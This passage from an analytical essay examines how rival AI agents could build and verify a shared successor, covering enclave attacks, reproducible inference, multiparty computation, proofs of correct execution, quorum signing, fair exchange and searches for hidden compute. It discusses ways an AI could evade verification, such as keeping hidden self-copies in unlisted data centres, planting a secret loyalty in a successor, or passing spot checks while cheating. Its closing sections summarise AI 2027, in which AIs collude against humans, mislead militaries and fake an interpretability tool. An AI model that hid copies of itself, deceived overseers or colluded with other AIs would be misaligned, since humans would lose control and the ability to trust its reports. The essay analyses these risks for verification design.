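which means that p must exceed about 27 per cent. Free equipment would lower that threshold by less than 0.02 percentage points. If a failed attack left no trace, however, B would lose only the price of the laboratory, and a 1 in 4,000 chance of success would justify the attempt. The same is true if A would find out but had already given up the means to respond. KU Leuven's statement that Battering RAM leaves no trace should therefore worry A more than the 50 euros.

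Dividing the resources among many devices helps less if the devices share a design, because B can reuse the same attack. Suppose 1,000 such devices each control $1 million, and B has to spend $10 million to develop an attack and $1,000 each time it uses it. Attacking one device would lose money, but attacking all of them would cost $11 million and yield $1 billion. If the rivals use several designs, B has to develop an attack for each, but the rivals also have to inspect each. Secret's master key is an even worse case, because an attacker had to break into only one machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, the network had a market value of $57 million, and their equipment cost less than $1,000.

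Cost estimates also go out of date, and a successor may have to last for decades. Chuang and colleagues cite the $170,000 figure from a study published in 2020, and within about five years they had done the work for less than a hundredth of that. Much of the cost of finding a new attack is skilled labour, which would be cheap for a rival that can run thousands of copies of itself.

Making extraction slow remains a useful defence where a stolen secret soon becomes worthless. If the successor changed its keys every week and a laboratory needed a month to extract them, B would always be too late. But the successor can't derive the new keys from the old secret, because B could then calculate them too. Both rivals would have to supply fresh random numbers each week, which they can't do if they have shut down.

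While a device is under guard, its resistance to attack is better measured in time than in money. If A's guards can arrive before B finishes the attack, it matters little whether B's tools cost 50 euros or 50 million. After the handover, though, A may have no guards left to send.

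## Designs that do not rest on one trusted machine

All the defences so far protect a single device, and B can take over the successor if it extracts one key from that device. The rivals could instead ensure that no single machine can give a valid order. They could run the successor twice, split its calculations between them, make it prove its work, or require signatures from many devices. Every version still needs locks on the factories and data centres that open only for correctly signed orders. The locks are simple, so they are easier to inspect than the successor.

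### Running the successor twice

A and B each run the agreed program on their own hardware. Each machine signs its orders with its own key, and the locks act on an order only if it carries both signatures. If B alters its copy and the two orders differ, the locks act on neither. A has to trust only the locks and the machine it built.

Both machines must receive the same inputs in the same order, so the rivals keep a numbered list of inputs that both have signed. They also jointly generate a seed for any random choices. A treaty program that works with whole numbers will then give the same result on any two correct processors, but a neural network may not.

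The reason is rounding, which also makes training hard to repeat exactly. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result, 100.4, rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total, 100.8, rounds to 101. A large model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, in an order that depends on the circuits and the software. The resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which token (word fragment) gets the highest score, and every later token depends on that one. If two machines had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each token, they would produce the same 1,000-token text 37 per cent of the time.

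Even a single machine can give different answers to the same question. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size varies with the load on the server (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025), and when it changes, the software adds numbers in a different order. The lab rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, and 1,000 runs of the same prompt then gave identical outputs. This method makes the server slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5 per cent, while Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts it at about 20 per cent. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut a whole server's throughput by 56 per cent.

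The successor has no other customers, so A and B can avoid much of this slowdown by fixing the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads every batch to a standard shape on ordinary servers, which lets it keep the faster operations.

Batch size is only one source of variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They also varied how the software split up a long prompt and whether it reused stored intermediate results. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations produced matching outputs in every comparison. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. The team's own program, Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Formal proofs cover its scheduling and main calculations, but they assume the compiler is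 correct.

These guarantees, like the definition of reproducibility in *BlockLock* (2026), apply to one fixed set of hardware and software, but A and B each have their own. Cankaya found that separate chips of the same model produced bit-for-bit identical results when the software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips also matched. Different chip models can produce different results because their circuits add numbers in groups of different sizes.

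The rivals could therefore buy the same model of chip. But if that model contained a trojan, B could trigger it in both machines by putting the right text on the shared list of inputs, and both would sign the same wrong order. Using different chips protects against this, and there are two ways to make their outputs match.

One design is to imitate the other side's chip in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every rounding decision of four Nvidia chips, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Software imitation is useful for spot checks but probably too slow for running the successor.

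It is better to avoid rounding differences altogether by using only whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, into a whole-number version that specifies every rounding step exactly. When it handled one request at a time, this version wrote text about as fast as a common 8-bit version. It was slightly less accurate than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher, and it chose the same next token in 86.3 per cent of cases. These differences don't matter for A and B as long as both test and run the whole-number version.

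B can still stop the successor by returning a wrong answer and blaming A. A method called refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied in 2011, identifies which machine is at fault. Each machine commits to a hash of its state after every step. A small trusted processor compares the two machines' hashes at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they first differ, and so on. For a calculation of a trillion steps, about 40 comparisons find the first step where the machines differ. The processor then carries out that step itself to determine which machine was wrong.

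This does not help if B switches its machine off. The referee could rule against whichever side stops responding, but then B could win by cutting A's connection. B can also use its copy of the successor for private experiments. If a neural network advises the treaty program, B could try a million versions of a report and submit the one that the network misjudges in B's favour. And if A shuts down at the handover, as in Dai's version, nobody is left to guard A's machine. Running the successor twice therefore suits rivals who both intend to continue existing.

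### Calculating with numbers that nobody can see

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate together with secret numbers that none of them can read. They split each number into random-looking shares, one for each party.

Suppose A and B add or subtract 100 until every result is between 0 and 99, so 107 becomes 7 and −10 becomes 90. They hold the secret numbers x = 7 and y = 5 like this.

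| | A's share | B's share | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| y | 90 | 15 | 5 |

A's share of 40 gives A no information about x, because B's share could be anything from 0 to 99. To add x and y, each side adds its own shares without exchanging anything. A gets 30 and B gets 82, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100.

Multiplication takes more work, because the product of two sums includes A's shares multiplied by B's. A and B prepare for it by creating shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Neither side knows any of these three numbers.

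| | A's share | B's share | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| b | 60 | 48 | 8 |
| c | 77 | 47 | 24 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. A gets 90 and 30, and B gets 14 and 67.
2. They exchange these results and learn that x − a = 4 and y − b = 97, which is the same as −3. Because a and b are random, this reveals nothing about x and y.
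3. It follows that xy = (a + 4)(b − 3) = c + 4b − 3a − 12. A calculates 77 + 240 − 150 − 12 = 155 and keeps 55. B calculates 47 + 192 − 159 = 80.
4. The two results are shares of the answer, since 55 + 80 = 135, or 35.

Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of a, b and c and requires A and B to exchange messages. They can create the sets in advance with a separate cryptographic protocol. Additions and multiplications are enough to carry out any program that runs for a fixed number of steps, though comparisons and other operations need many of them.

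In the version above, B could add 10 to its final share, which would change the answer to 45 without A noticing. Cryptographers call a protocol semi-honest secure if it protects secrets only as long as everyone follows the rules, and maliciously secure if it also withstands parties who break them. Rivals need malicious security. A common way to get it is to give every secret x a tag equal to k times x, where k is a secret number that the parties also hold only in shares. To change x by 10 without detection, B would have to change the tag by 10k, but it doesn't know k. Real protocols use much larger numbers than this example, so B has practically no chance of guessing k.

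The running times for language models are discouraging. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way, at about five minutes per token. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days. PUMA is only semi-honest secure, and it needs three parties, but there are only two rivals. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers with modern graphics processors took about 3 seconds for one pass of BERT-large over 128 tokens, a quarter less than the earlier system Sigma. BERT-large is an older model with about 340 million weights that analyses text but doesn't write it. FuseFSS is also only semi-honest secure, and the 3 seconds exclude the preparation for each pass. Much of the delay in such systems comes from communication (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, 2026), so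 faster chips alone won't remove it.

A treaty program needs far fewer operations than a neural network, so A and B could run it this way with malicious security. They could also create the successor's signing key in shares and produce each signature together without assembling the key. A thief who opened one box would find only a random number. The machines could periodically refresh the shares, for example by adding 25 to A's share of x and subtracting 25 from B's. The shares would become 65 and 42, which still make 7, but a thief who stole one machine's share before the change and the other's after it could not combine them to recover x.

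In principle, the rivals could also keep a neural network's weights in shares, which would prevent B from experimenting with the network in private. But then neither side could examine the weights, so A would have to accept a network it had never inspected.

B can still enter false information or refuse to continue. It may also learn the result and quit before A learns it, which is the problem of fair exchange. If B captures A's machine, it has both shares and controls everything.

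### A fast machine that proves its work

The rivals can build a slow processor that both trust, but they may have to run the successor on fast chips that neither trusts. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to use both kinds of hardware. An ASIC is a chip built for one task. They noted that only five countries had the most advanced chip factories within their borders. Chips from an old factory could perform up to 100 million times worse on a combined measure of speed, chip area and energy use.

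In their design, the fast chip does the calculation and produces a proof that the result is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof. For some real calculations, their system, Zebra, performed at least as well as the slow chip alone. The gain is modest because proving a calculation takes much more work than doing it. Zebra's accounting also left out the preparation that each type of calculation requires. Wahby, Ji and colleagues later presented a successor, Giraffe, in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, and counted the work of preparation, proving and checking together.

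Zebra and Solberg's Sable both depend on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a checker confirm a very long sum without adding it up. For example, let f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and suppose the fast machine claims that the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The machine sends the formula 2 + 7X, which should equal f(X, 0) + f(X, 1). The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
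2. The checker picks a random number, such as 5. The formula gives 37, so the machine now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37.
3. The machine sends 11 + 15Y, which should equal f(5, Y). The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
4. The checker picks another random number, such as 4. The formula gives 71. The checker calculates f(5, 4) itself, also gets 71, and accepts.

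If the machine had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step, such as 3 + 6X. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula almost always gives the wrong value at a number chosen at random from billions. Here it gives 33 instead of 37. The machine then has to support another false claim, which the checker catches at the end by calculating f itself. With 40 variables instead of two, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 rounds and one calculation of f.

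Engineers can turn this exchange into a file by deriving the random numbers from hashes of the machine's own messages. Anyone can then check the file at any time. Engineers can also express a neural network's calculations as sums of this kind, with extra techniques for steps such as rounding.

Proofs for language models have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) still described them as prohibitively slow, estimating that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days if every token needed its own proof. A year later, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a model with 400 billion weights. The table compares it with Sable, with an earlier system called zkLLM, and with an experiment on a small model in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

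| System | Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens | Proof time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 32 processor threads | 16 | 526 s | 0.03 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | Nvidia A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | Nvidia H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 110 |

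The systems differ in hardware and in what they prove. Sable covers every token of an answer, including any random choices. FlashProve by default checks only one token per request, and it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. It also hides the model's weights, but A and B don't need that because they both know the successor's weights.

Making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 72 to 94 times over a standard system. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

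Both new systems prove the calculations of a whole-number version of a model, so the rivals would have to use that version as the successor. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which an ordinary version of FlashProve's model wrote 192 answers, and none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one, but it is still demanding for a very simple chip. One core of a modern processor checks Sable's 135-megabyte proof in about 19 seconds, performing around 4.2 million hash operations. The 6502 processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector would take about a twentieth of a second per hash, so it would need more than two days for the hashing alone, and about four centuries to run the model. A chip from a 90-nanometre factory would be a more practical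 checker, and inspectors have had good results with chips of that kind.

The software that checks the proofs must also be correct. FlashProve comes with a slow checker that its developers proved correct and a fast one that they only tested against the slow one. Rivals should use the slow checker if they have time.

Checking only random parts of a calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the fast machine commits to all its intermediate results, and the checker inspects a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. Like spot checks on training, this method can miss a single false result. It may deter cheating on a thousand small transfers,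 but B might risk being caught to cheat on one decisive transfer.

With full proofs, B can own the fast machine but cannot issue a false order. B can still feed the machine false information or refuse to run it. Since nobody has to trust that machine, A can keep one too, and the successor works as long as either machine runs. Each side can also build its own checker, but if the locks need approval from both checkers, either rival can block any order. Having the locks check the proofs themselves prevents this, but the rivals then have to inspect a more complicated lock.

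### Sixty-seven signatures out of a hundred

The rivals could also build 100 devices, each with its own key, and have the locks act on an order only if at least 67 devices have signed it. This minimum is called a quorum. Each device runs the treaty program independently to determine whether to sign. If the devices use a neural network's output, they can all check the same proof of the network's computation.

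Requiring 67 signatures from 100 devices prevents B from getting two contradictory orders approved if it controls no more than 33 devices. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one honest device belongs to both, and it won't sign both orders. The other 67 devices can also carry on without B's 33. With 34 keys, B could split the 66 honest devices into two groups of 33 by controlling their connections, show each group a different order, and add its own 34 signatures to each group's 33.

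Suppose B captures all 100 devices and opens them to extract the keys. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, B gets about 20 keys, far short of the 67 it needs to sign. If the probability is 0.8, it gets about 80 and can sign anything. The following figures assume that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of extracting each key | Expected number of keys | Chance of getting at least 67 |
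|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 99.9% |

A quorum turns mediocre protection for each device into very good protection for the whole, but it adds little if each device is badly protected. Even at 0.2, opening every device would leave none of them working, so B would stop the successor without taking it over.

B is far more likely to reach 67 keys if all the devices share a flaw. If there is a 20 per cent chance that B knows an attack that works on every device, and B can otherwise open none, B gets either 100 keys or 0. The expected number is still 20, but the chance of reaching 67 rises from practically zero to 20 per cent. The attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors in the previous section were of this kind, since each worked on a whole family of chips.

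The rivals could use several designs. With four designs of 25 devices each, B needs to defeat three of them. If it has an independent 20 per cent chance of defeating each design, it succeeds 2.7 per cent of the time. With ten designs of ten devices each, it needs to defeat seven, and its chance of success falls to 0.09 per cent. But separately made designs often have flaws in common. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. All 100 devices also follow the same treaty, and a mistake in its text would make them all sign the wrong order even if nothing were stolen.

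The rivals must also decide where to put the devices. If A and B each hold 50, neither can reach 67 alone, but either can stop the successor by switching off 34. If they lower the quorum to 50, either can give orders alone. No other division between two owners avoids both problems, because A can act alone if it holds enough devices for a quorum, and B can block any order if A doesn't.

They therefore need a third location. With 33 devices on A's territory, 33 on B's and 34 on neutral ground, the other 67 still form a quorum if B destroys all of its own. But if B can extract keys from its own devices and captures the neutral site, it also has a quorum of 67. The site therefore needs guards that neither side controls, and rivals who could find such guards might not need a successor.

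### How they compare with a sealed machine

Speed is the main argument for a single sealed machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes secure enclaves as the only practical protection for language models because cryptographic methods are so slow. That argument has since weakened, because attestation keys have been extracted from processors that provide these enclaves and cryptographic proofs have become faster.

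The designs can also be combined. For example, A and B could each run the network on their own fast chips, have one of the machines prove the result, and have a quorum of simple devices check the proof and sign the order.

| Design | Speed | What A has to trust, besides the locks | Who can stop the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sealed machine | Close to normal | The jointly built chip, its enclosure and the secrecy of its key | Anyone who can reach the machine or set off its alarm |
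| Running the successor twice | Close to normal if the batch size is fixed, with twice the hardware | A's own machine, and the absence of a flaw that both machines have | Either rival |
| Secure multiparty computation | About five minutes per token for 7 billion weights, without malicious security; practical for a treaty program | A's own machine and the cryptography | Either rival |
| Proofs of correct execution | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing time | The checker and the cryptography | Either rival if both checkers must approve; otherwise only someone who can stop every proving machine or the checker |
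| Quorum of 67 out of 100 | Close to that of one simple device, plus the time to collect signatures | At least 67 honest devices, with no flaw common to all | Anyone who can disable 34 devices |

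## Handing over resources and looking for hidden copies

Suppose A and B have built a successor that satisfies both. They still have to give it their data centres, factories and energy supplies, and neither wants to go first. If A gives up its means of fighting while B keeps its own, A gets 0 and B gets 90.

### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

Handing over a data centre mostly means handing over keys, because whoever holds them can sign the orders that control its doors, power switches and computers. If A and B had no successor, they might try to swap keys directly. Cryptographers call an exchange fair if either both sides get what the other promised or neither does. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties who only send each other messages can't guarantee a fair exchange by following a fixed procedure. Messages arrive one at a time, so one party must be the first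 to have everything it needs, and it can then stop and leave the other without its half.

Procedures that involve chance reduce the problem but don't remove it. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved this for a simpler task, in which two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages. One of them can always bias the result by quitting at the right moment. At every point, each party has a provisional result that it will use if the other quits. These results agree only half the time at the start, because neither party has heard from the other, but they always agree at the end. If the procedure has r rounds of two messages each, the chance of agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. The sender of that message can look at its own provisional result before sending it. If it likes the result, it sends the message, which brings the other party's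 result into line. If it doesn't, it quits and leaves the other party with an older result that is less likely to match.

More rounds make the bias smaller, and in 2009 Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev found a procedure whose bias shrinks as fast as Cleve's proof allows. In 2008, Dov Gordon and colleagues showed that some other joint calculations can be completely fair, such as finding which of two numbers from a small range is larger. But Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that a fair exchange of valuable items requires a third party that both sides trust. In a 1997 design by N. Asokan and colleagues, the two sides deal with each other directly and turn to the third party only if one of them stops.

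A and B have no such third party, but they can build one. The successor can take charge of the exchange as follows.

1. A and B each order their locks to stop obeying them and wait for the successor. Each lock sends the successor a signed confirmation.
2. If every lock on an agreed list has confirmed by the deadline, the successor signs a statement that the transfer is complete.
3. If any confirmation is missing, the successor signs a statement that cancels the transfer.
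4. The locks obey the successor once they receive the first statement, or return to their previous owner if they receive the second.

Database engineers use a similar procedure, called two-phase commit, to keep several computers consistent. Its known weakness is that the other computers have to wait if the coordinator stops responding. If B cut the cable to one of A's factories after step 1, nobody could control the factory until someone repaired the connection. A would lose production, but B would not get the factory.

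### The fallback clause

Dai addresses the fear of going first with a fallback clause in the successor's instructions. The successor carries out the agreed division only if both rivals transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that rival would have.

| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 35 |
| **A keeps its resources** | A 35, B 35 | A 35, B 35 |

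Without the clause, the successor would keep the peace even if B held back, which would leave A with 0. The clause ensures that A loses nothing by transferring, and A gains 15 if B also transfers.

In the discussion of Dai's proposal, forum members worked out which agreements this kind of merger can sustain. Their condition is similar to Tennenholtz's for program equilibria. An outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it gives each player, on average, at least what that player can guarantee itself, which is 35 here. If both players expect at least that much, each can submit the same plan, along with a fallback that limits the other to 35, however much that reduces its own payoff. Neither player would then gain by submitting something else.

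The clause is hard to write because, to act exactly as A would, the successor needs A's war plans or A's way of making decisions, and B would read them during the inspection. A may prefer a clause that returns its resources, in which case A must not shut down until the transfer is complete. But a return takes time. If the delay reduced A's payoff in the ensuing conflict from 35 to 30, A should transfer its resources only if 50p + 30(1 − p) exceeds 35, where p is the probability that B follows. This requires p to be above 0.25.

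The rivals also have to define what counts as failing to hand over resources. If the smallest omission triggers the fallback, a forgotten warehouse could start a war. But both sides will keep the full allowance if the clause lets them hold back 5 per cent.

The clause doesn't protect A from a successor that secretly serves B, since such a successor would ignore it. A should still hand over its resources only if the chance that someone has rigged the successor against it is below 30 per cent.

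### A transfer in ten parts

A and B can limit what they risk at any moment by transferring their resources bit by bit. For example, each might control resources worth 50 and give up a tenth of them at a time.

If A and B delivered the parts directly to each other, the plan would fail, starting with the last part. Once A has delivered its tenth part, B has nothing more to gain by delivering its own, so B keeps it. A foresees this and withholds its tenth part too. The ninth part then becomes the last that either side expects to receive, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to every part back to the first. Ending the exchange at a random moment would help, because a side that withheld a part would always risk losing many later ones.

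Delivering the parts to the successor works better, because each one makes the successor stronger. As a rough example, suppose a war destroys 30 of the 100 units and the two camps divide the remaining 70 in proportion to their strength. Equal rivals then get 35 each, as before. If B breaks the agreement, A and the successor fight B together.

| Parts delivered by each side | The successor holds | Each rival holds | B's payoff if it then starts a war |
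|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 5 | 3.5 |

The tenth part is now the one that B has least reason to withhold, since it would be fighting 95 units with 5.

If the successor secretly serves B, A's payoff also falls the later A finds out, from 31.5 after one part to 3.5 after nine. A patient saboteur would have the successor behave perfectly until A was too weak to resist, so nine honest deliveries are poor evidence that the tenth is safe. Transferring in parts protects A against a rival that stops delivering and against faults that appear early, but it doesn't replace inspecting the successor.

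Some resources can't be split into tenths. For example, if one control centre commands all of B's weapons, B either keeps the centre or gives it up. The rivals should transfer such resources under the all-or-nothing procedure described above.

### What would deter a hidden copy

B could hand over everything on the list but keep an unlisted data centre containing a copy of itself. Suppose this copy can later seize control and get 90 unless A or the successor finds it first, which happens with probability d. If discovery leads to open conflict, B stands to gain 40 or lose 15, as in an attack on the successor. Cheating is then worse for B only if d is above 40/55, or about 0.73.

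A deposit lowers this threshold. A and B could instruct the successor to reduce the share of any side that hides a copy, so that the cheater ends up with 10 instead of 35. B then expects 10d + 90(1 − d) from hiding a copy, so honesty is better when d is above 0.5. This works even if B has shut down, because the payoffs measure how well the world serves B's goals, and the successor can serve them less.

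The forfeited share must not go to A, because A could then gain by building a data centre, putting something resembling B inside and leading the inspectors to it. Mistaken punishments would also weaken B's incentive to be honest. If the successor wrongly punished an honest B 5 per cent of the time, honesty would be worth only 48, and d would have to exceed 0.525.

Inspectors may need years to reach these figures. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site in any one year, they have a 51 per cent chance over two years and a 76 per cent chance over four. The deposit would be enough to deter B if the hidden copy needed two years of preparation, but the threat of open conflict would be enough only if it needed four. Neither would do much to deter B if the copy could strike within a month.

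### Proving that a machine has forgotten

Even a valid attestation can't rule out that another device is running something else, or that the old agent is still stored on the same premises.

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a partial solution for a single machine, called a proof of secure erasure. They designed it for cheap devices, such as sensors, that have a small memory of known size.

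1. A sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory. The last piece of this data is a key.
2. The device uses the key to compute a hash of all the data and returns the result.
3. A computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite its old contents to store all of it. Because the key comes last, the device can't hash the data as it arrives and then discard it. A small permanent program carries out the exchange, and A can load new software afterwards. Perito and Tsudik found the method too resource-intensive for routine checks but practical for updating a device or wiping it.

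Larger memories take longer to fill. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 accelerator take about 11 minutes, and a 20-terabyte disk takes nearly two days. In 2014 Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias reduced the amount of data to send by having A send a short seed, which the device uses in a calculation that needs almost all of its memory.

The proof fails if the device has memory that A doesn't know about or can pass the data to a helper. B can also copy its weights to a disk before the test begins. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues in April 2025, one highly capable AI takes up about 10 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard disk. A can't expect to find every disk on B's territory. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it on chips, so A should look for undeclared chips instead.

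### Keeping the known machines busy

During the transfer, B's declared machines will have some spare computing power. Suppose a data centre can do 100 units of work a second and its agreed duties take 60. A could give it tasks that use the other 40 and are easy to check, such as searching for inputs whose hashes begin with a certain number of zeros. If the answers come back on time, the machines should have had no capacity left for anything else.

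The test depends on A knowing how fast B can work. If B has found a method 20 per cent faster than any A knows, it finishes the tasks with about 33 units and has nearly 7 left. B could also send the puzzles to a few Bitcoin-mining machines, which compute hashes thousands of times faster than AI accelerators, and use its accelerators for its own purposes. Large matrix multiplications would be a better choice of task, because AI accelerators already do them very efficiently. Both kinds of task waste electricity and leave B with no computing power for emergencies, so rivals would want to use them only for short periods.

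### Finding undeclared computing power

Research on finding hidden chips has mainly considered treaties between states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI. Their plan relies on AI chips being expensive, specialised and made by only a few manufacturers. To locate existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections at short notice and tips from whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better monitoring devices were ready.

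Under the plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Training runs of more than 10^22 arithmetic operations would require approval, and those of more than 10^24 would be banned. At the speed Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in their notes, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so the limit on chips fits the ban on large training runs quite well.

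It fits the rivals' problem less well, because B has already finished its training and only needs to run a copy. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a network with a trillion weights if each takes one byte. They draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 15 to 20 American homes, and would fit in a cellar. A power company would notice a hidden centre with 100,000 chips but might well miss one with sixteen.

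Rodriguez and Cox describe a related proposal by a co-author of AI 2027, called Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results. They report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. They also report a claim that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But B's hidden copy may not need to keep pace to do harm. If A and B had two million accelerators between them, the 1 per cent outside large data centres would be 20,000, enough to run 1,250 copies on 16 chips each. These copies couldn't outproduce the successor, but they might find a way to disable it.

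A should also avoid relying on B's cooperation for information. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally. An independent estimate of how many chips B has would be especially useful before the transfer, when A can still refuse.

### Consensus-1 in AI 2027

Two detailed pieces of fiction describe what a handover between rival AIs might look like. In AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain develops Agent-4, an AI whose goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. In one branch of the story, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a more capable AI, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, also has goals of its own. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans.

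Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. By 2029 both sides have swarms of armed drones and new missiles, and the AIs propose to end the arms race by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it runs on. They say Consensus-1 will help both America and China flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. Under international monitoring, America replaces all its chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same with its own.

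In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, neither AI needs to trust the other. Each country would replace its machines gradually while the other watched. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight all of its adversary's machines and the 30 per cent of its own that already ran the new, treaty-bound AI. Either side could hide data centres, but once most of a country's machines ran the new AI, the treaty would oblige those machines to hunt down the hidden data centres.

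AI 2027 describes a second version of the deal in the branch where OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, an American AI that is loyal to its developers, and offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They write a public peace treaty as a decoy, and the machinery that enforces it also enforces their private agreement. Factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries install them at the same pace over several months, so that neither gains an advantage by stopping. Once the new chips are a large majority on both sides, a country that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war, so the AIs don't need to find every old chip.

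### Testing the 30 per cent example

The example's arithmetic is sound if the two countries are equally strong. A side that breaks the agreement has 35 of its 50 units left, and it faces the other 15 plus its adversary's 50. Under the assumptions used for the ten-part transfer, its payoff would be 24.5, less than it could have got from open conflict at the start.

But those 15 units matter only if the new AI can use them in a fight. If B puts the new chips in buildings that it still controls and connects them to its own power stations, it can switch them off when it breaks the agreement. B would then have 35 units against A's 50 and get about 29. That is still less than 35, but the treaty-bound machines on its territory would have weakened B only by being unavailable to it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in a note that the countries could replace the most important chips first, so that even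 an early breach would set back the country that broke the agreement. The new AI would also need to control its own electricity supply and guards.

A more serious weakness is that an AI with the skill to design Consensus-1 could also give it a secret loyalty. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the design would be easy once researchers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they choose, because they could then make it follow a treaty as readily as any other instructions. But in their own story, Agent-5 uses its skill for a very similar deception. It builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

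An AI as capable as Agent-5 might catch its tricks, but DeepCent-2 is less capable. In 2028 Agent-5, the American AI, is far beyond the best humans in every field, while DeepCent-2, the Chinese one, is only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, considers their cooperation implausible because of this imbalance and the friction of negotiating. The imbalance would matter even more when they checked the successor. DeepCent-2 would need a successor simple enough for it to understand, or proofs that it could verify itself, and a superintelligence meant to govern the world is unlikely to be that simple or to come with such proofs.

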